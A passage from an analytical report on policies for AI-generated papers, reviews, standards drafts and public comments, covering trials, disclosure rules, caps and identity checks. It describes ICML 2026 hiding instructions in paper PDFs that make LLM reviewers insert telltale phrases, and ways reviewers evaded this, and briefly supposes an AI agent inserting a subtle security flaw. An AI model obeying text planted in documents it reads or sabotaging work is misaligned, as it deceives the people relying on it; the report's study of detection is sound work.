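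Among reviewers who had used an LLM, about 76% said it saved time, 76% that it improved their reviews, and 57% that it made them more confident. The trial found no difference in confidence between the two policies, but both findings could be true because the policies changed AI use so little. People are also poor judges of their own reviewing. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers' confidence did not correlate with the quality of their reviews, as measured by criteria such as whether their claims had support.

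About 83% of these LLM users said they would stand behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. The other 17% were hesitant about at least some claims they had taken responsibility for. Using an LLM may not have caused their hesitation, because Kim and colleagues didn't ask reviewers who had worked without one, and some of those reviewers may have had doubts too.

### AI feedback at ICLR 2025

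*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM system that gave feedback on human-written reviews at ICLR 2025. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, it posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. The reviewer could ignore them. The system couldn't change the review and had instructions not to suggest new criticisms.

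Five LLM steps, all using Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced the feedback. Two wrote suggestions independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and the last put them in the right format. Automatic tests then checked the result. Processing a review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. Of the reviews in the feedback group, 18,946 received feedback. Most of the others were already good enough, and 829 got none because the feedback written for them failed the automatic tests.

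Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. But the 26.6% figure excludes reviews that didn't need feedback, and the researchers couldn't exclude such reviews from the control group in the same way. At least 22.4% of all 22,467 selected reviews were revised after feedback. Using that figure reduces the effect from 17 percentage points to about 13 or slightly more, which is still large for a message that reviewers were free to ignore.

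The revisions were mostly small additions. Being selected for feedback made a review 14 words longer on average, and reviewers who revised theirs added about 80 words. Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked only reviews by people who adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% applies only to that group. The researchers comparing the reviews may also have favored longer ones, as readers did in the NeurIPS experiment.

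The feedback concerned clarity much more than correctness. For example, one reviewer wrote that a paper's theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the system asked why this was a problem, the reviewer named earlier work that did not need the assumption and explained what the authors could add. The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage in the paper that showed it.

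Authors wrote responses that were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback, and the reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement, which is plausible, since authors can say more in response to a specific criticism. The system may have improved the reviews, but it also led to slightly more reading for everyone, and there is no evidence that it saved anyone time.

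The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though the data are also compatible with an increase of about three percentage points. As at ICML, nobody checked whether the conference had accepted better papers.

### Decisions under a heavier load

None of the experiments described here tested whether decisions get worse when submissions increase. At ICML, both groups of reviewers worked in the same crowded year, and the same was true at ICLR. The trials can compare rules under the workload at the time but can't show what would have happened with half as many papers.

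A conference could test whether volume makes decisions more arbitrary by randomly giving some reviewers two papers and others six. Separate committees with light and heavy loads could then judge the same papers. If pairs of committees with heavy loads disagreed much more often than pairs with light loads, that would show that volume has this effect. Thakkar and colleagues recount that NeurIPS did something similar in 2014, without varying the load, and that about a quarter of the decisions differed between its two committees. To avoid harming authors, the organisers could use only the decisions of committees with a normal load.

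To test accuracy as well as agreement, researchers could plant errors in papers and count how many the reviewers find. The errors would need to be ones that unhurried reviewers usually catch, so that a heavier load could measurably lower the detection rate. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified the planted flaw, even without an increased load.

Neither of the early experiments tested how officials cope with volume. Weiss withdrew the Idaho comments before they could burden the agency, and Kreps and Kriner sent each legislator only four or five emails. An agency could run such a test on an old docket without affecting any real rule. It could give two teams the comments it had to answer, mixed with 500 AI-written comments for one team and 20,000 for the other. Both teams would have the same time and software, and the agency would count how many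 of the comments requiring an answer each team missed.

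## Rules on disclosure and permitted AI use, and how well they are followed

A venue can ask people to disclose their use of AI, forbid certain uses, or let them use any tool and hold them responsible for what they submit. Many venues combine these approaches, but their rules differ in force. Conferences can reject the papers of people who break the rules. Standards bodies have so far produced only advice and proposals, and two successive US Congresses have considered a bill on computer-generated comments without enacting it.

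### Advice and proposals at standards bodies

The W3C's guidance comes from its Advisory Board, which advises staff on strategy and process. The board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) is only advisory, since neither the W3C nor its members have endorsed it. It is the board's first public position statement, according to W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*. Hidde de Vries, who describes himself as an AI sceptic, wrote the statement with Elena Lape, whom he calls much more optimistic.

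The note describes using an LLM as "a matter of personal choice" and says "each individual is responsible for their own output". It recommends LLMs for building demos, writing tests, finding gaps in a standard and suggesting names for new features. It warns against giving them members' confidential information and against leaving meeting minutes entirely to them, because an LLM may attribute a view to the wrong person.

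The board uses the term "second-hand burdening" for what can happen when people automate long arguments and leave others with more text that has less thought behind it. Personal responsibility only partly solves this. Others can ask a sender to correct a false statement, but an accurate 3,000-word message may still waste an hour of a group's time, and it is hard to say what its sender did wrong.

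The IETF's most detailed text on the subject is a proposal by one participant, Brian Carpenter's *Principles and Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (2026), on who should count as the author of an RFC. Authors would remain "entirely responsible for any content generated by AI" and could not list an AI tool as an author. Carpenter considers using AI for translation or grammar correction no different in principle from using a spelling checker, so authors would not have to mention it.

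The draft's August version also says that if AI created a substantial part of a document, "this is expected to be disclosed" in the acknowledgements. The wording in early June was "must be disclosed". Carpenter marks the August sentence as an open issue.

Even if the IETF adopted this text, it would do little to help working groups that complain of too many AI-written drafts. The guidelines apply only to the final copy of an RFC, and few Internet-Drafts become RFCs. Each RFC publication stream could also make its own exceptions.

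### The IETF's argument about disclosure

Participants had been arguing about disclosure since February, in the thread Hilliard started about "slop". Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to disclose that they had used AI tools to write an Internet-Draft, but not for emails. Levine expected the people with the worst drafts to lie, either because their English was too poor to understand the rule or because their employer paid a bonus for publishing an RFC. He did not object to asking, but said the IETF had to be ready for people who ignored the rule.

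Carpenter suggested adding two yes-or-no questions to the submission form, one on whether the authors had used AI to produce the draft and one on whether they had personally verified the AI-generated material. He thought there would be "no harm, no shame" in saying yes if everyone had to answer. The verification question is probably more useful, because an author who claims to have verified a draft full of invented references has made a statement that others can show to be false.

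Christian Huitema asked what "AI-generated" would mean. An author may refine a prompt many times until the result is acceptable, have an LLM improve a draft, work with it paragraph by paragraph, or start a sentence and accept the ending the software suggests. Carpenter replied that the form need only ask whether the authors had used AI at all, because the IETF couldn't reasonably ask for details. That question doesn't require a definition of "AI-generated", but if most authors come to use AI for something, most will answer yes and readers will learn almost nothing. In a W3C discussion, Phillip Long wanted people to disclose any LLM use beyond help with grammar. That would tell readers more, but authors would have to judge for themselves what counts as help with grammar.

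Michael Richardson wanted the IETF to decline LLM help altogether, mainly because of the copyright risk. Carpenter couldn't see how it would do that.

In June, Martin Thomson argued against disclosure in a message that Eliot (2026) quotes and answers. Thomson said that every AI disclaimer he had seen was an attempt to avoid responsibility for the text, and asked, "Why let people duck responsibility that way?" He would rather prohibit such notices in RFCs. He said that, as a reader, he cared about an author's choice of tools about as much as the name of their Word template.

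Eliot agreed that authors must take responsibility and suggested asking them to confirm it when they hand over a document, and perhaps again at their final check before publication. But he thought honesty required them not to take credit for work they hadn't done. He also wanted a record of where text came from, so that if someone later found an AI agent misbehaving, for example by inserting a subtle security flaw, people could find the other documents it had worked on.

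Thomson's objection seems answerable, because a rule can state that disclosure doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility, as Carpenter's draft in effect does. Levine's objection is harder to meet, because false answers can make disclosure misleading.

Suppose a standards body receives 1,000 drafts, including 400 written largely by AI. Careful submitters checked the text of 300 of these and disclosed AI use in 80% of them. Careless submitters checked nothing in the other 100 and disclosed AI use in only 20%. A reader who skips every draft with a disclosure misses 240 careful drafts and avoids 20 careless ones, but still has 80 careless ones to read. About 8% of the drafts with a disclosure are careless, compared with 11% of those without. If careless submitters disclosed AI use as often as careful ones, the shares would be 25% and 3%, and a disclosure would be a useful warning.

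Levine also pointed to an approach that doesn't depend on disclosure. He compared AI slop to other messages that disrupt a group's work, and said that senders aren't excused because they believe their messages are fine. A chair who took this view would only have to show that the messages were disruptive, regardless of whether AI wrote them.

### Binding rules at conferences and on arXiv

Under ICLR's binding rules for its 2026 conference, "any use of an LLM must be disclosed", and authors and reviewers were "ultimately responsible for their contributions". Authors had to describe their LLM use both in the paper and on the submission form.

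In November 2025, after Pangram published its scan of the conference, the organisers explained how they would enforce these rules. They would desk-reject papers for extensive, undisclosed LLM use. They would also reject papers with false claims or invented references, which they treated as breaches of the conference's code of ethics. Reviewers who posted reviews with such faults could have their own papers rejected. Only the penalty for undisclosed use required the organisers to establish that someone had used an LLM.

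ICML 2026 banned some reviewers from using LLMs and allowed others certain uses. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs of submitted papers for LLMs to include two particular phrases in their reviews. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000. A person might use one of the phrases by chance, but would hardly ever use both. People also checked each case by hand before the organisers acted.

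This method identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to work without LLMs. The organisers desk-rejected 497 papers connected with these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. ICML required most papers to have an author serve as a reviewer, so it could punish the reviewer by rejecting the paper. This penalty gave the ban force, but it also punished co-authors who may not have known about the review, such as a PhD student who could lose a year's main publication.

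The hidden phrases caught only the most careless cases. A reviewer could have avoided detection by retyping the paper's main points for the LLM or by deleting the two odd phrases from its output. The trial's detector results and anonymous survey both suggested that many more reviewers had broken the ban. The method may work less well in future because reviewers now know to look for hidden text. Under ICML's permissive policy, finding the phrases would have been much weaker evidence of a violation, because those reviewers were allowed to give an LLM the paper and have it polish their prose.

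arXiv allows authors to use LLMs, but anyone who puts their name on a paper takes responsibility for all of it, however they produced the text. In 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors who plainly had not checked an LLM's output would be banned for one year and then face stricter conditions for submitting. His examples included invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes. The moderators need clear evidence in the paper itself, so a high score from an AI detector isn't enough.

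### Federal comments: a recommendation and two bills

In rulemaking, nearly all the proposed duties fall on agencies, not commenters. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), an advisory recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, encourages agencies to use software that groups duplicate comments. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports that the recommendation also asks agencies to "welcome" mass comments filed once with many signatures and to consider other ways of displaying comments online. Under the recommendation, people who find a comment falsely filed under their name should be able to ask the agency to remove it from the online docket or take their name off it.

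The advice on signatures has become harder to follow since Regulations.gov stopped collecting the number of people an attached file represents. Organisers can still upload the signatures, but the site does not add them to the docket's total.

The Comment Integrity and Management Act would have turned some of this advice into law. Its first version had support from both parties, and the House Oversight Committee's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, and several other Democrats voted for it. The House passed it in May 2024 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). A Senate committee replaced the text and sent the bill to the full Senate on 17 December. The last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024)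 is its placement on the Senate calendar that day. The bill died when Congress ended its term less than three weeks later.

Representative Clay Higgins introduced a successor, H.R. 9643, in July 2026. On 22 July the House committee voted 24 to 19 to send an amended version to the full House, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Legis1 reports that the vote split along party lines this time. This bill will also expire unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

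The change in the vote is hard to explain from the text. The version Higgins introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), is nearly identical to the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), which the committee had considered earlier. Both would have let an agency post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. The committee's chairman, James Comer, then offered the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which drops that power. Higgins said the changes addressed the Democrats' concerns, but every Democrat who voted opposed the bill.

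Comer's version would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment, and to label mass comments. Within a year of enactment, each agency would need a policy on how it posts and considers computer-generated and mass comments. The bill would not require commenters to disclose AI use, and it leaves open what happens to a comment that fails the human check.

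The check would also miss much of what worries the bill's supporters. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins recalls finding repetitive comments from "false profiles". But a consultant's employee who files comments by hand under stolen names would pass the check, because the employee is human and the bill does not require agencies to confirm that the name is real. An honest shop owner who uses an AI agent to fill in the form might fail it.

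Under the definitions, a comment is computer-generated if software, including AI, primarily generated its "substance". This seems fairer than counting words, since the parent who had a chatbot write a comment about fireworks arguably still supplied the substance. But the test is hard to apply because the agency sees only the text and can't tell whose idea it was.

A mass comment is one of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments that organisers arrange for different people or organisations to submit. That could include letters whose wording an LLM has varied, but officials would have to compare their meaning. The bill says it doesn't affect how an agency considers mass comments. It has no such provision for computer-generated comments, so an agency might try to give them less weight, although it would still have to answer any significant ones.

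Agencies would have to adopt their policies within a year, while the Government Accountability Office would have two years to recommend how to identify computer-generated comments and report how common they are. The first policies would therefore be based largely on guesswork, though agencies could revise them later.

ACUS is returning to the subject with a new project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including their use of AI, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). It asked for the public's views in October 2026, in a notice that PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* summarises. The consultants are working towards a meeting of the full conference in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies are unlikely to get new recommendations before then.

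### Labels for published text in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public "on matters of public interest". It exempts most text that a person has checked. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for this duty to begin, and authorities can fine those who break it.

Text that has gone through "human review or editorial control" is exempt if a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A news site that automatically posts AI-written summaries of council meetings must label them, unless an editor reviews each summary and the publisher takes editorial responsibility for it. A signature from someone who never looked at the text would not be enough.

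The duty does not cover personal, non-professional use of AI, so it wouldn't apply to a resident who has a chatbot write to an agency. It might apply to a lobbying firm, but a court might not regard the firm's comment as informing the public, because a comment's main purpose is to persuade officials. Research papers and technical standards will usually qualify for the exception if their authors and editors do their jobs.

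APNIC suggests that Europe's expectation of disclosure could one day extend to IETF documents cited in telecommunications rules. Regulators could ask for that, but Article 50 is a weak basis for it. The Act does not require a label once somebody has checked the text and taken responsibility for it, which is closer to Thomson's position than to Hinden's, and an RFC goes through a great deal of human review before publication.

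Article 50 separately requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing. If such marks survived in text, a venue could check for them instead of judging by style. But paraphrasing the text with another model can remove many kinds of mark, so checks would mostly identify people who weren't trying to hide their use of AI.

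### Compliance and its costs

| Rule | Main demand | Force | Penalty for the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C Advisory Board note | Responsibility for one's output | Advisory | None |
| Carpenter's RFC guidelines | Responsibility, and perhaps disclosure | Proposed | None |
| ICLR 2026 | Disclosure and responsibility | Binding | Desk rejection |
| ICML 2026, for reviewers | No LLM use, or only certain uses | Binding | Desk rejection of their own paper |
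| arXiv | Checking any AI output | Binding | One-year ban |
| ACUS recommendation | Better handling of comments by agencies | Advisory | None |
| H.R. 9643 | A check for human submitters, and labels on mass comments | Proposed | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Labels on some published text | Binding | Fines |

The best evidence on disclosure comes from journals, and it shows that most authors who should disclose AI use don't. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors submitting to its journals to say whether they used AI. When it ran the AI detector Pangram on manuscripts submitted in 2024, it found AI text in about 23% of the abstracts, but fewer than a quarter of those authors had disclosed using AI. Some may have used it only to polish their English and thought that this didn't count. Pangram could also be wrong in individual cases, but its errors would have to be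 far more common than they were in tests to explain a gap this large.

Authors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because disclosure reduces trust in them. In 13 experiments reported in 2025 by the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect. People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use.

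An author who expects to be caught should therefore disclose AI use, but one who doesn't may prefer to take the risk. If exposure reduces trust three times as much as disclosure does, staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. In Saha and colleagues' tests, Pangram labelled about three quarters of the AI-polished reviews as human. For someone who uses an LLM only for polishing, the chance of exposure is probably well below a third.

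Distrust of people who disclose AI use also affects discussions. Feng had openly described using AI to put independent ideas into English, and Farrell still stopped answering. APNIC notes that disclosure lets readers avoid AI-assisted text on principle, though they may miss useful ideas. That choice is reasonable for a volunteer with little time, but it discourages others in Feng's position from disclosing their AI use.

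Much of this burden falls on people who aren't native English speakers. They have more reason to use an LLM, so a rule that covers "any use" makes them disclose more often than colleagues who write easily in English. They may also find the rule harder to interpret, as Levine pointed out. A researcher who writes a paper in Korean and has an LLM translate all of it has used the tool extensively, even if every idea and result is their own. Under ICLR's rules, failing to disclose this could get the paper rejected.

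Exempting translation and grammar, as Carpenter proposes, would remove most of that burden. But anyone could then claim to have used an LLM only to fix their English, and a venue can rarely prove otherwise. A venue that wants to protect non-native speakers may do better to ask whether authors have checked the final text and can defend it, since non-native speakers can answer that as easily as anyone else.

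### Why checkable faults are easier to punish

When a conference accuses an author of having an LLM write a paper, the evidence is usually a detector's score or a reader's impression of the style. The author can't disprove the accusation, except perhaps with old drafts, and may have used the LLM only in ways the rules allow. If the conference instead says that a reference doesn't exist, the author can settle the matter by producing it. Anyone can repeat that check, and the result doesn't depend on how fluent the author's English is.

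The penalty is also easier to justify, because an invented reference wastes readers' time and may lead them to rely on a finding that nobody made, whether the author or an LLM invented it. A review written with a banned LLM can still be accurate, so ICML had to punish the breach of an agreement and did not need to show that the review was bad.

Checking references still takes some care, because people mistype titles and papers change their names between the preprint and the journal. If software wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references as missing, a paper with 50 of them would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrong flag, and a conference with 20,000 such papers would get 10,000 wrong flags. At three minutes each, a person could clear them in 500 hours, or 90 seconds a paper. Investigating how each author used AI would take much longer, but a conference that skipped this manual check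 would accuse thousands of innocent people.

Enforcement also depends on someone checking the submissions. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported at least 100 invented citations in around 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted the year before, so several reviewers had missed the ones in each paper. The organisers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the research, which is a fair argument against automatically rejecting a paper for a single bad citation. Several references to nonexistent papers are stronger evidence that the authors didn't read what they submitted, which is the conduct arXiv's ban is aimed at.

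Authors can also use software to check references, so invented ones will probably become rarer, even in papers that nobody has read carefully. Venues would then need to look for other faults, such as a number in the text that doesn't match the table, or code that doesn't produce the reported result. An agency hardly needs a sanction for comments on a proposed rule. If a commenter's main evidence is a study that doesn't exist, officials can say in the preamble that they couldn't find it.

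## Limits on who may submit and how much

Caps, fees and entry requirements reduce the number of submissions that arrive, and nobody has to decide whether an LLM was involved. By contrast, organisers can find an invented reference only after somebody has opened the paper. A cap mainly affects people who submit a lot, while an endorsement rule mainly affects people who have never submitted before.

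### Caps on each author

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person two submissions per calendar month, counting rejected papers and all subjects together. Each person can also have only three active submissions at a time, a limit that dates to 2024 according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon. Boboris calls the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Before AI, moderators restricted only people who submitted far more than anyone could normally write, but it is no longer clear how much a person can normally write.

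Thomas Dietterich gave the main argument for the cap in a statement quoted by Gault (2026). He said that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

The cap may have reduced submissions even though October's total was a record. October is a day longer than September, and submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. At that rate arXiv would have received about 42,900 papers, roughly 700 more than it did. The cap might account for the difference, but so might ordinary variation. But if people over the limit had been sending a fifth of all papers, an effective cap should have caused a visible drop. Either they sent a small share of the total or they found a way around the cap.

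A team can easily get around arXiv's monthly limit, because arXiv counts each paper only against the person who uploads it. Five coauthors who share the uploading can submit ten papers a month, while someone who works alone can submit two. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to have different coauthors do the submitting. Avasthi (2026), in a critical blog post organised with an LLM's help, points out that arXiv itself advises coauthors to coordinate, and that a paper mill (a business that produces fake papers) can do the same.

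Avasthi thinks the cap will instead hurt a laboratory with three papers ready after two years' work, or a student posting thesis chapters. Most of them can wait a month, a fairly mild harm unless they have a deadline. The rule on rejected papers may do more damage, because an author with an unusual paper could lose half the month's allowance if a volunteer rejects it. The author can avoid this by withdrawing the paper before arXiv announces it.

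Conferences that cap submissions usually count a paper against every coauthor, so coauthors can't avoid the cap by taking turns as the submitter. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) lists several such caps. The computer-vision conferences ICCV 2025 and CVPR 2026 each allow up to 25 papers per author, and the database conference VLDB allows twelve a year and two a month. Newcomers don't have 25 papers for one deadline, but a student can be unable to submit their only paper because a senior coauthor has already reached the cap.

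### The harmonic quota

Shah proposes charging each author less for a paper with more coauthors. The organisers choose two numbers: N₁, the number of papers someone may submit if they always work alone, and N∞, the number they could submit if every paper had infinitely many authors. Each author has a budget of N₁, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) × 1/Hₐ, where Hₐ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a.

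In Shah's example, N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20. A solo paper counts as 1 toward an author's limit of 2. For a paper with five authors, H₅ is 137/60, or about 2.28, so the paper counts as 0.1 + 0.9/2.28, or about 0.49, for each author. An author who always works in teams of five can therefore submit four papers. The table compares this with a fixed cap of two and with a "per-capita" rule that divides each paper's count equally among its authors.

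| Authors on each paper | Fixed cap | Harmonic quota | Per-capita rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 papers | 2 papers | 2 papers |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 40 |

The per-capita rule gives authors a reason to add names. Shah uses a model of scientific credit that earlier researchers checked against surveys. In this model, the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of 1/Hₐ. Suppose a solo author adds four people who did nothing. The author's credit per paper falls from 1 to 0.44, but the per-capita rule lets them submit ten papers and collect 4.4 credits instead of 2. Under the harmonic quota, they can submit only four papers and collect about 1.75 credits, less than they would get by working alone. Two solo authors who put their names on each other's papers would also lose, since they would use 2.8 units of their combined budget instead of 2.

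Some organisers may find this too strict for large teams, so Shah offers a more generous version. Organisers could, for example, allow ten papers to someone whose papers all have 20 authors. A five-author paper would then use about 0.37 credits from each author, and the author with four fake colleagues could submit five papers for about 2.2 credits, so padding the author list would again give a small advantage.

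The protection depends on authors caring about shares of credit. Someone whose employer pays a bonus for every paper, however many names are on it, would still gain from doubling their output. An invented coauthor would also bring no budget problems, so a venue has to know who its authors are. A student could still find that a supervisor's budget had run out. Shah suggests that organisers could consider a larger budget for people who review and a partial refund for accepted papers. A refund would target carelessness more directly than the quota does, because authors would get back some of their budget for good papers.

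### Six applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, reported that AI tools had enabled principal investigators, the researchers who lead a project, to submit more than 40 distinct applications in one round (NIH, 2025). Starting with the round due on 25 September 2025, it accepts no more than six applications from each investigator in a calendar year. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count towards the limit, but applications for training and conference grants don't.

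A researcher who submits three proposals and resubmits each once has used the whole allowance. According to University of Maryland, Baltimore's guidance for staff, *NOT-OD-25-132*, an application counts toward the year in which an NIH advisory council is due to consider it, so one sent in the autumn may count toward the next year's allowance.

NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few investigators, because only a small percentage averaged more than six applications a year. It therefore seems well targeted at people who submit many applications. It is also hard to evade, since applications come through institutions that know their researchers. It is probably hardest on investigators who depend entirely on grants and have to keep applying until one succeeds.

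Funders can also restrict applicants whose last proposal failed. Shah cites the European Research Council, where a review panel that used to handle 50 to 150 proposals now gets more than 250. The council's president announced tighter limits on resubmission in April 2026, and the council partly reversed them after researchers objected. Such limits reduce the number of weak proposals, but they also affect applicants who are still learning to write proposals.

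### Fees and reviewing duties

IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an artificial intelligence conference, charged $100 per submission but waived the fee if none of a paper's authors appeared on another submission. The waiver avoids much of the usual unfairness of fees, because an independent researcher with one paper pays nothing while a team that submits ten pays $1,000. A student with one paper still owes $100 if a supervisor who co-wrote it appears on another submission, though the laboratory will often pay.

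The fee works as a deterrent rather than as payment for reviewing, since $100 would pay the conference's reviewers only about $11 an hour for three reviews of three hours each. But it wouldn't deter anyone whose employer gives a large bonus for publications. An agency could hardly adopt such a fee, because people who can't spare the money have the same right to comment as anyone else.

Instead of charging a fee, a venue can require authors to review other submissions. In its May 2025 cycle, ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language-processing conferences, asked prolific authors to review more papers in proportion to how many they submitted, and warned that it might desk-reject the papers of those who didn't. If every paper needs three reviews and its authors have to supply as many, submitting ten papers means writing 30 reviews, which takes 90 hours at three hours each. Unlike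 a cap, this rule lets people submit as many papers as they like if they do their share of the reviewing.

However, an LLM can write the reviews as easily as the papers. A careless author who submits ten bad papers can now also write 30 bad reviews, some of which will decide whether good papers are accepted. Honest first-time authors may be willing to review but not yet qualified. Requiring authors to review therefore means that someone must check their reviews, and conferences are already short of the experienced area chairs who would do it.

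### Endorsement on arXiv

An author needs an endorsement before submitting to an arXiv category for the first time. An email address at a recognised institution used to be enough, but since 21 January 2026 first-time authors have needed an established arXiv author in their field to vouch for them (Jones, 2026). People who had already posted in the same section are exempt.

arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper. They should check that it suits the subject, but don't have to verify that it is correct. They must have written a certain number of recent papers in the field themselves. arXiv advises graduate students to ask their supervisor, which is easy if they have one. In mathematics, an author can also get an automatic endorsement, but according to arXiv's page on *Math Endorsement*, this takes both an institutional email address and a paper that a coauthor has already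 submitted. An amateur without coauthors has to persuade a stranger.

The endorser, a stranger to the submitter, then does part of the moderators' work without having volunteered for it. Monperrus, a researcher who has published conditions for endorsing people, asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review, because reading every paper in depth takes too long. An endorser can also ignore the request.

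*Open Letter* (2026) recounts an independent researcher's dispute with arXiv. The researcher complained that the endorsement system disadvantages certain groups and proposed a provisional route in which arXiv's own staff would review the paper. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account, but the exclusion it describes follows directly from the endorsement rule, because someone can have a good paper and know nobody able to endorse it.

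Endorsement would be easier to defend if newcomers submitted most of the bad papers. A researcher with data on arXiv told the research institute Data & Society that the surge came mainly from new submitters, who had learned in minutes how to imitate a research paper. Dietterich later blamed a small group of prolific authors instead. These accounts could both be true if many of the prolific authors are new.

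Suppose a server gets 1,000 papers a month. Twenty people send ten each and 800 people send one each, including 100 newcomers. A monthly cap of two papers per person removes 160 papers and affects only the 20 heavy submitters. An endorsement rule that half of the newcomers can't satisfy removes 50 papers and shuts out 50 people. If the heavy submitters are also new and half of them fail to get endorsed, the rule removes 150 papers in total, still fewer than the cap, and shuts out 60 people, three times as many as the cap affects.

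arXiv's totals suggest that endorsement did little to hold down volume. It received about 26,000 submissions in September 2025, a record at the time, and 40,363 a year later, when the stricter rule had been in force for eight months. Growth might have been faster without it. But people who already had access could submit as before, and an endorsement, once obtained, puts no limit on what they send next.

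### Review articles and position papers

arXiv has also restricted what people may submit. In *Attention Authors* (2025), dated 31 October, it announced that its computer science section would take review articles, which survey earlier research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Both are easy to write with an LLM because they need no new results. arXiv was getting hundreds of review articles a month, and described many submissions as "little more than annotated bibliographies", as 404 Media reported.

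arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing practice. It had never officially taken such papers as a matter of course, but moderators had let some in if they were interesting and came from a known researcher. On paper, then, the change removed a privilege of well-known authors. In practice they may keep some of it, since referees seem to be kinder to a famous name.

The restriction shifts work from arXiv's volunteers to reviewers elsewhere, who are no less busy. It also delays good work. A researcher's criticism of a new policy might not appear on arXiv until after the policy has been settled. But unlike endorsement, the restriction doesn't block newcomers' experimental results, and someone without contacts can meet the requirement by submitting to a journal.

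### Checks on public dockets

An agency can't easily cap the number of comments per person because it usually doesn't know who is commenting, and many comments come without even an email address. To enforce a cap, it would first have to check commenters' identities in some way.

To confirm a comment by email, an agency sends a link to the address on the comment and accepts the comment only after someone clicks the link. This would have stopped most of the comments filed under stolen identities in the net neutrality docket, because the links would have gone to the people being impersonated. They would also have learned of the impersonation years earlier. Email confirmation works less well against invented people, because anyone who owns an internet domain can receive mail at as many addresses as they like, and a script can click the links.

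Bot checks have a similar weakness now that AI agents can use an ordinary browser. The checks can also obstruct blind commenters and others who rely on assistive software. Limits on bulk filing slow down a crude script, although Weiss's script in the Medicaid experiment got past such a limit by switching internet addresses. A strict limit could also block a library or union office where many people share a connection.

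Identity verification, for example through a government login or an official document, would be much harder to defeat. It would prevent most false attribution and make it possible to cap submissions per person. But it can't show that commenters wrote or even read what they sent, and it wouldn't stop a campaign whose supporters had all agreed to take part. It would also exclude people without the right documents and many foreigners, who are currently allowed to comment on American rules that affect them.

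It would also end anonymous comment, which has some legal protection in related settings. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But in *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that states may generally disclose the names of people who sign referendum petitions. Neither case was about rulemaking, so it is uncertain how far an agency could go in requiring names.

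Anonymity is useful to the agency too. A worker may know that a foundry evades a safety rule but fear losing their job, and an undocumented immigrant may have something useful to tell the Census Bureau about who won't answer its questions. If a comment contains a checkable fact or a good legal argument, the agency doesn't need the writer's name. Names matter more when the evidence is the writer's own experience, or when people treat the number of comments as a measure of support. An agency could make verification optional, mark verified comments, and still read the rest. Everyone could still comment, but an anonymous claim of 35 years' experience would count for less.

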